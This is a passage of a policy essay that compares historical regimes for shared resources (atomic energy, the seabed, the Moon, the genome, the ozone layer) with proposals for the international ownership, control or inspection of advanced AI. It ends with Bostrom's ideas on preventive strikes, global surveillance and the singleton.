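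Baruch's vanity made agreement harder. He rewrote the earlier plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the negotiations. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as equal military power on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

Some of the lessons they draw are encouraging. A proposal that would normally have looked naive became the official policy of the most powerful country in the world, largely because people were frightened and had just lived through a war. Scientists helped put it on the agenda. But much of the support was shallow, and some came from people who backed control only if their own country gave up nothing. Fear of the bomb also led some people to favour war or the threat of it. Several American generals wanted to attack the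 Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, called for the United States to threaten war.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, so they put more weight on how people behaved during it than on how it ended. They also note that, unlike nuclear technology in 1946, AI is built mostly by private companies, has clear economic value already, and poses dangers that are harder to see than a ruined city. More hopefully, they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology still tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

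The warning is limited because nobody tried international ownership of atomic energy, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The episode does show how hard it was for two rivals, only one of which had atomic bombs, to agree on a safe way to move to international ownership. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much more modest step. It inspects nuclear plants but leaves them in national hands. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, nonetheless counts nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy.

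### The deep seabed

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, gave a speech about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that lie loose on the ocean floor several kilometres down and contain copper, nickel and cobalt as well as manganese. In the speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), he cited an estimate that the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. Mining and processing a ton of nodules might cost about $28.50, and the metal in it would be worth between $40 and $100.

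Pardo feared that the countries with the technology would take the seabed for themselves. In the introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), the ocean scholar Elisabeth Mann Borgese wrote that he expected a race to divide it up, much as the colonial powers had divided Africa. He proposed that the seabed beyond national limits should become the common heritage of mankind. No state could own it, and a new international body would manage its wealth for everyone and only for peaceful purposes.

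The idea spread quickly. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Agreeing on rules for mining the seabed was much harder and took another twelve years.

Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention set up the International Seabed Authority to license mining. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two areas of equal estimated value. The Authority would let it mine one and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. Since the company did not know which area it would get, it had a reason to choose two equally good ones.

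The Enterprise would need technology to mine the reserved areas, so Part XI required mining companies to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Part XI also limited production, partly to protect countries that exported the same metals from mines on land. Pardo had warned in 1967 that unrestricted seabed mining would hold down the prices those countries received.

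President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, objecting to the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, among other things. Most other industrial countries also stayed out. By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect with almost none of the countries that could mine the seabed or pay for the Authority.

In 1994 states agreed to drop the compulsory sale of technology, so the Enterprise would have to buy what it needed on the market or form joint ventures. The agreement also removed the production limits and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

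The wealth has been slow to appear. Later surveys put the nickel in the richest known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, at about 270 million tonnes, less than 2 per cent of the figure Pardo gave for the whole Pacific. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the mining, counts more than 40 governments that want a moratorium because of possible damage to seabed life. In the summer of 2026 the Authority's annual session again ended without agreement on rules for commercial mining, according to the German news report *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

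Meanwhile the United States has begun to act alone, under a 1980 law. Companies hold or have applied for American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the one already designated internationally for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Most of the applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for 25 years. Some of the claims overlap with areas that the Authority holds in reserve for developing countries. If American licences lead to mining there, a company could take minerals that the rule was meant to set aside for those countries.

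The first test is close. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision by mid-December 2026 on its application for an American exploration licence and a permit to mine commercially in international waters, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over the government's handling of the exploration application, arguing that it withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In a separate case, a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans in November because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court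 Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). Both cases rely on American law. Because the United States never joined the convention, opponents of the mining have stronger legal grounds in the Endangered Species Act than in the principle of the common heritage of humankind.

No company has yet mined the seabed commercially, so the regime has produced no mining profits to share. Even the new American interest may be partly speculative. In US waters, a company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

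### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon but leaves open who may keep what they dig up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle this by making the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Once mining was about to become feasible, its members promised to set up an international regime to share the benefits fairly, giving special weight to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that had explored the Moon.

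Few countries joined the agreement. It took effect in 1984 after only five ratifications, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left it with 17 members. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. India signed but did not ratify. In the United States, the L5 Society, which promoted space settlement, campaigned against the agreement because it feared that nobody would invest in mining under rules that did not yet exist. Eric Drexler, who much later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped with the campaign.

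The countries that could reach the Moon have since moved away from holding its resources in common. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles under which extracting resources does not in itself amount to claiming territory.

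No lunar mining industry existed in 1979, so commercial pressure at the time can't fully explain the space powers' refusal to join. Countries that couldn't reach the Moon gave up nothing by joining, but the members were asking the space powers to accept an obligation of unknown size and could offer them little in return.

### The human genome

In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, declared that the human genome is the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". An early draft had called it the common heritage of humanity, without the qualification. The drafters worried that this wording would suggest collective ownership, as with the seabed, and nobody wanted an international authority to license the use of people's genes. The drafters mostly wanted to protect human dignity.

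The declaration also says that the genome "in its natural state" must not give rise to financial gains. This left room for patents, because a company could argue that a gene it had isolated in a laboratory was no longer in its natural state. By 2005 American patents covered about a fifth of human genes. Myriad Genetics used patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from offering tests for them. The US Supreme Court ended this in 2013, when it ruled that isolating a gene does not make it an invention.

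Scientists did more to make the genome common than the declaration did. In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole sequence, met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of it online, preferably within 24 hours, for anyone to use for free. The main funders, including the American government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supported the policy and could make it a condition of their grants.

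A rival company, Celera, began its own sequencing in 1998 and charged businesses for access to its data. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes in the public data from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions, which lasted two years at most, reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

This is good evidence that free access can speed up discovery, but weaker evidence that everyone gains. By 2018 about 78 per cent of the people in large studies linking genes to disease had European ancestry, so the results were often less useful for everyone else.

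### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty, and it doesn't assign ownership of anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and covered many more chemicals. Every country has joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

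Self-interest explains much of this. The economist Scott Barrett pointed to an American government estimate from the time that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the estimated benefit to the United States was about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. This is an extreme case of a large country having reason to pay for a global public good by itself.

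Free-riding was still a danger, since a country that kept making cheap CFCs could sell them to everyone else. The protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund covered their added costs of switching.

Companies kept their patents on the substitutes. Some Indian and Korean firms complained that the owners would not license them at an affordable price, so the arrangement was a poor example of sharing. But the treaty guaranteed chemical companies a market for replacements, which they developed much faster than many people had expected.

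Scientists could also catch cheats. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries had reported almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese government acted against illegal producers, emissions fell back within about two years. Scientists had discovered the problem without entering a secret factory, and the delay did limited harm.

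### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could others check compliance? | Who had the capability? | Commercial value | Did it already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | Only by entering mines and secret plants | One state, with a few others not far behind | Uncertain | The uranium did, but only one state had bombs |
| Deep seabed | Mostly, since mining ships work in the open | A few companies from rich countries | Supposedly vast, still unproven | The nodules did, but mining systems did not |
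| Moon | Mostly, since launches are easy to see | Two states in 1979 | Speculative | Yes |
| Human genome | Easily, since data are either online or not | A few large laboratories | High for some genes | The genome did, but nobody had read it |
| Ozone layer | Yes, from air samples and trade records | A small number of chemical companies | Real, but substitutes were possible | The ozone layer did, but many substitutes did not |

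Five cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most, but they rule out some simple answers. Easy verification is not enough for success, since the attempt to hold the Moon in common failed even though launches are easy to observe. Difficult verification was one of the main obstacles to atomic control, but it has had little to do with the seabed regime's troubles.

Having only a few capable actors made the CFC negotiations simpler, since a few companies made most of the gas, but it also let two countries make the Moon Agreement irrelevant by staying out. The outcomes differed partly because of what countries lost by refusing. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade, while a space power that rejected the Moon Agreement lost nothing. Similarly, the United States has not joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea but still expects to be able to sell metals from the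 international seabed.

Commercial value has mattered most when it seemed close. In 1970, when nobody was mining the seabed, the United States had little to lose by voting for common heritage. It objected once negotiators specified what its companies would have to hand over, and its present applications follow new concern about supplies of critical minerals. This supports Bostrom's advice to make promises early, though the seabed case also shows that a country can abandon an early agreement in principle once the details are negotiated.

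### Resources and capabilities

Manganese nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, and nobody can claim to have made them. They will still be there if countries argue about them for another fifty years. But somebody will probably build a feasible technology during an argument that long, and countries will then be arguing about taking it away from its owner.

Rules for a resource can also consist mostly of prohibitions. States comply with the ban on claiming the seabed by making no claims, and an authority can mark each licensed area on a map. Sharing a capability, by contrast, requires its owner to act. A mining company would have to hand over its designs, train people to use them, and repeat both steps when it improved its machines, because old designs soon lose their value. Much of what makes a technology work is the experience of the people who built it, which a treaty can't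 transfer in writing.

The law of the seabed allows an unusually direct comparison between sharing a resource and sharing the technology to collect it, because Part XI covered both. When states revised the treaty in 1994, they kept common ownership of the nodules but dropped the compulsory sale of the machines that would collect them. The comparison is not perfect, because other things had changed by then too, including a general turn towards free markets.

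Some capabilities can be controlled through a resource they depend on, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed to control the atomic bomb through uranium. This works only while the resource is scarce and has no good substitute. It also requires states to let outsiders into their mines and factories, which Stalin would not do.

The human genome sequence is the best example here of a capability that became common. It cost billions of dollars to produce, and the laboratories could have kept it to themselves. It became common because its funders supported open release before most of the work was done. They could not make Celera release its data, because Celera had raised its own money, but its control was limited because the public project was giving the same sequence away.

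## Proposals for shared ownership or control of advanced AI

AI companies will not stop building more capable models while governments negotiate, so a plan to share ownership or control of advanced AI has to start quickly. It also has to deal with anyone who stays out of it and races ahead. Most proposals copy an organisation that governments set up for another purpose. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people can.

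### A joint laboratory

The best-known model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. In a "CERN for AI", governments would pool money, researchers and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several possible aims for such a laboratory. It could build leading general models, apply AI to problems such as clean energy and medicine, or work only on understanding and controlling AI systems.

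*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a European version. Member countries would have the final say. The first members would be the European Union, its partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two boards of independent experts would advise on the laboratory's mission and on scaling up and deploying its models. Other countries could join later in a lower tier, an arrangement meant to protect the most sensitive technology. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's existing plans fall far short of what CERN did for physics.

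Governments would pay for the laboratory, and the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* puts the budget at €30 to 35 billion over three years. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, about 25 times that budget. With the European budget, a laboratory could do a great deal of safety research but probably could not stay at the frontier of AI development.

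Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, raises the problem of secrecy. CERN can publish its physics because nobody can do much harm with it, but a laboratory close to building AGI would have to protect its models from theft. Having staff from all over the world, and perhaps diplomatic protections, would make this harder.

CERN's history also doesn't show how to deal with defectors, because CERN never had to stop anyone from doing physics elsewhere. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that CERN has focused on fundamental science rather than technical standards. Companies and countries outside a joint laboratory could go on building AGI as carelessly as they liked. Bostrom argues that preventing this would require every capable country to give up its own project and ban private ones, and he doubts that they are willing. Even Brundage, who is excited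 by the general idea in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is not sure that it is the right overall plan.

### The Intelsat model

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial precedent, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They describe its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). In 1962 the US Congress authorised the creation of a company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

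Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

Voting shares depended mainly on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and never less than 50.5 per cent. The United States could therefore block any decision. But to pass an important one it needed another 12.5 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5 per cent for certain decisions, including budgets and launches. In practice most votes were unanimous.

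The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. It wanted partners mainly because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it accepted less control later in exchange for a quick deal. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

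MacAskill's 2026 note includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply. They would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt.

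The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Later investors could buy 23 per cent, but corporate investors would get no votes. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", half divided equally among them and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, this 10 per cent share would come to about $12 a person a year.

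With 52 per cent, the United States could take most decisions by itself. Major ones, such as deploying a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could stop them. The founders' agreement matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 votes out of 77, which is just over two-thirds.

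Members would need permission to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train any model outside the project. Non-members that respected the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and their share of the profits. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade in CFCs.

The United States, with half the data centres on its soil, would be the member best placed to cheat. MacAskill proposes giving the leadership of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. He also proposes encrypting the models' weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

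He expects to be wrong about many of these details, and he concedes that such a small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population. He and Hadshar also left open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. This is a serious gap, and the history of Intelsat doesn't fill it, because the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink and so had little to lose by promising to share control later. If it expected its lead in AI to grow, it would give up much more by making the same promise.

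### Open global investment

Bostrom's 2025 proposal would let people and governments all over the world fund the companies developing AGI by buying shares in them. Each company would still operate under the laws of the country where it is based, and no new international organisation would be needed. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. He thinks the present situation already resembles his model, since Alphabet and Meta sell shares to the public.

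A share in the profits need not bring much control. In Bostrom's example, whose numbers are only illustrative, all shares earn profits, but some carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. Anybody could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, with the thousand-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. If 1 per cent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes.

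The host government could still ban an unsafe product, or halt development until the company met safety standards. In exchange for wide investment, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise harder to break, Bostrom suggests that foreign governments hold cryptographic keys, and that the company's data centres run only while enough of them keep sending a signal. With 15 key-holders and a minimum of six signals, at least ten countries would have to stop signalling to shut the data centres down.

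Rules may change too slowly for a technology that improves within months. Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. He suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials work inside the company.

Rival countries would probably keep their own AI projects. But a Chinese fund that owned part of the leading American company would lose less if that company won. In the race model, this would mean lower enmity and less reason to cut safety. If the host government wanted a single leader, it could also refuse licences to domestic competitors and restrict chip supplies to foreign ones.

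Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would shut out the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

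The comparison is of little use for judging how the poorest people would fare, since they own nothing in either case. The girl in Azerbaijan would have to hope for cheaper products, public services paid for by taxes on the profits, or a charity that bought shares on her behalf. Bostrom acknowledges the inequality and asks what realistic alternative would give such people more.

### Whether Bostrom has left the common good principle behind

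The common good principle of 2014 requires developers to work for everyone's benefit, but in the 2025 paper Bostrom assumes that the profit motive will shape much of what an AGI company does. He hopes that charities with a duty to all humanity will own a significant part of the company, and suggests that it might be a "public benefit corporation", which has a legal mission beyond profit. But his model requires neither, so a company could sell shares worldwide, obey the law and still work mainly for its shareholders.

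Bostrom still prefers a world in which all of humanity works together "for the common good of all", and describes plans like open investment as second-best options in case that proves unattainable. He had also allowed for commercial rewards in 2014. But his earlier principle set a condition that developers had to meet to build superintelligence at all, and open investment sets no such condition.

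Protecting investors and sharing profits are hardest to reconcile when the profits are very large. Bostrom wants governments to pledge not to impose confiscatory taxes, so that investors feel safe. A later government that wanted to tax a windfall and share it with the world might have to break that pledge. A windfall clause, in which a company commits in advance to share extremely large profits, would avoid the conflict if the company adopted it before selling its shares, because investors would know about the commitment when they bought them.

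### Inspection without ownership

An international body could instead leave AI with its present owners and limit what they may do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes an organisation to set safety standards for advanced models, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national rules with institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

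A licensing system of this kind might work as follows.

1. A company applies to its government before it starts a training run above an agreed size.
2. The government grants a licence if the company meets the international standards.
3. International inspectors check the data centre and test the finished model.
4. If they find a violation, they report it to the member states, which decide on a penalty.

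Companies would still pay for their own models and choose their customers, so governments would have to fund only the standards and the inspectors. Enforcement is the weak point. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Baruch wanted to remove this obstacle in 1946.

The size limit would also have to keep falling. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that took 10²⁷ calculations at the start would take about 10²⁶ two years later, so developers could build it without applying for a licence.

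### How the designs compare

| | Joint laboratory | Intelsat for AGI | Open investment | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the AI? | Member states | Member states and investors | Shareholders anywhere | Its present owners |
| Who decides? | Member states, with expert advice | The United States, with other founders on major questions | Managers and voting shareholders, under the host's laws | Companies, within international limits |
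| Who pays? | Governments | Members and investors | Investors | Companies, with governments paying for inspectors |
| Who gets access? | Members, in tiers | Members, then countries in good standing | Customers, unless the host restricts sales | The companies' customers |
| What happens to defectors? | Nothing, without a further treaty | They lose AI-related trade | The host can restrict licences and chips | Member states decide on penalties |

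Open investment could start soonest, because company law and stock markets already exist. Countries signed the Intelsat agreement two years after the American law that led to it, but they were allies and one of them, the United States, was far ahead in satellite technology. The IAEA was founded eleven years after the Baruch Plan.

An Intelsat for AGI would be the safest of the four proposals if it achieved a real monopoly, because it could pause development for months without anyone overtaking it. It would lose much of that advantage if China stayed out and kept up. Open investment in several companies would leave the commercial race in place. Investment in a single company might allow the same pause, but only if governments suppressed its competitors. Inspectors could reach every developer if every country with large data centres let them in.

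All four proposals would spread the benefits unevenly. Only MacAskill's plan sets aside a share for countries that have not invested. A joint laboratory could do more for poor countries by giving away medical or agricultural research, but only if its members chose to.

Open investment requires the smallest political concessions from the companies and governments that now lead in AI. MacAskill thinks the United States would be more likely to accept his plan if its leaders expected AI to start improving explosively. Other countries might then threaten to withhold the Dutch-made machines used to produce advanced chips. But the United States would also be most tempted to act alone under those conditions.

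None of the designs satisfies all four meanings of "common good".

| Design | Public good in economics? | Owned in common? | Run for everyone's benefit? | Does everyone have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Only what it publishes | Yes, by its members | If its charter requires it | Only member countries, through governments |
| Intelsat for AGI | No | Partly, by members and investors | That is the stated aim | No, mostly the founders |
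| Open investment | No | No, though many people own shares | Not necessarily | No, mainly voting shareholders |
| Inspection | The safety is, but not the AI | No | Only in reducing risk | Through governments, if all of them join |

### Where governments stand in late 2026

The official initiatives of 2026 mostly concern standards, testing and training, and do not put AI companies or their models under common ownership. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*,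 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres's proposal is close to the inspection design, but he has no power to impose it. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, meant to give all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country has a voice. GDN Online reported that the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva, was meant to discuss how to set rules, not to produce a treaty.

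Participants in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of access to computing power. The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South, but did not oblige them to.

China has gone further and founded an organisation. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval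 to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

The agreement's stated purpose, to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity", resembles half of Bostrom's common good principle. But the ministry's summary mentions no limits on dangerous models, no inspections and no shared ownership. The practical offers so far are modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and that the organisation is outside the UN system. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) sees the organisation as part of a contest between China and the United States to set global norms for AI.

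On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

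The American government has its own arrangement with companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor can find problems that a company has missed, but an auditor chosen and hired by the company is not the independent oversight Guterres asked for.

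President Donald Trump has accepted some guardrails, as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Without American agreement, international inspectors could not enter American data centres, and MacAskill's project would lose its majority shareholder.

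Very little of this is legally binding. Guterres's call and the Barbados statement are requests, while the Paris Call and the White House accord are voluntary promises. China's organisation rests on a treaty, which can bind the countries that approve it once it takes effect, but the published aims would require little of them. The Council of Europe's older convention on AI is legally binding, and its signatories include the European Union, Britain and the United States, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not give anyone a share in AI or a vote on how companies develop it. Countries that sign a treaty also don't have to carry it out until they ratify it, and the United States has never ratified the seabed agreement.

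## Who would govern in humanity's name

No body that governments have set up so far could make a powerful country stop building a dangerous technology. In his 2002 example of self-replicating machines, Bostrom would have let other countries use force to stop a country from building them, even before it had attacked anyone.

Bostrom would allow such a strike only if persuasion had failed, inaction was very likely to end in existential catastrophe, and the attackers used no more force than they needed to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Under those conditions, he thought, the usual ban on violating another country's sovereignty no longer applied. He regarded the mere decision to press on without enough regulation as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". He also wanted democracies to debate the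 question well in advance, because voters would be reluctant to support a strike without proof of the danger, and that proof might not come before the catastrophe itself.

The size of the stakes could justify far more than this. Suppose that a war would kill ten million people and that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, as in Bostrom's best-known calculation. The war would save as many lives as it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive counted, it would have to lower that chance by one in 800. Bostrom's requirement that catastrophe be very likely must therefore come from moral principles other than this arithmetic, and he left room for them by calling maxipok a rule of thumb. Without those principles, a government could use the arithmetic to justify almost any war.

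Governments also make mistakes about other countries' weapons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The unilateralist's curse makes a mistaken attack more likely when several states could each strike alone. Requiring them to agree would help, but Bostrom allowed for a powerful nation acting by itself.

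### Preventive policing

Bombing a laboratory would not stop people from making a weapon at home. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom asked what would protect a world in which such a weapon existed. He suggested that making people less malicious, so that half as many would use the weapon, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or thousands to ruin civilisation, and halving the number helps only if it brings the number below that threshold.

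States would instead have to catch nearly every attacker beforehand. Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. AI reviews the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. At $140 a person, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output a year.

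A system for identifying people who would use weapons of mass destruction would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose that 800 people in the world would use such a weapon, and that the system catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. Eight attackers get through, and the police investigate 800,000 innocent people, about a thousand for every attacker they catch. Civilisation would survive if each attacker could destroy one city, but probably not if one of them could start a pandemic that kills billions.

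A pandemic weapon would also make domestic policing an international matter, because a single country that did not monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compared a state that refused to monitor them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He concluded that some dangers would require both intensive policing and a global authority able to impose it. He added that, for this purpose alone, one dominant superpower would be enough. Enforcement by one superpower might make everyone safer, but most of the world would have no say in it.

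Bostrom warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people more timid and conventional. A state could build the system and leave it switched off, but he called this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government might switch it on. He also warned that waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, since the system would take years to build and a recipe for a weapon could spread online within hours.

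He hoped technical safeguards would help, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone could look at a recording. In 2002 he had favoured the writer David Brin's idea that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. The 2019 paper reaches no conclusion on whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers.

Some critics doubt that the problem is as bad as Bostrom feared. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and worried about relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself listed narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine, and checking the backgrounds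 of laboratory staff. He thought such measures would cover only some of the possible dangers. But they address biotechnology, where he thought a dangerous discovery especially plausible, and they don't require monitoring most people.

### The singleton

A singleton could carry out such a programme everywhere. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else.

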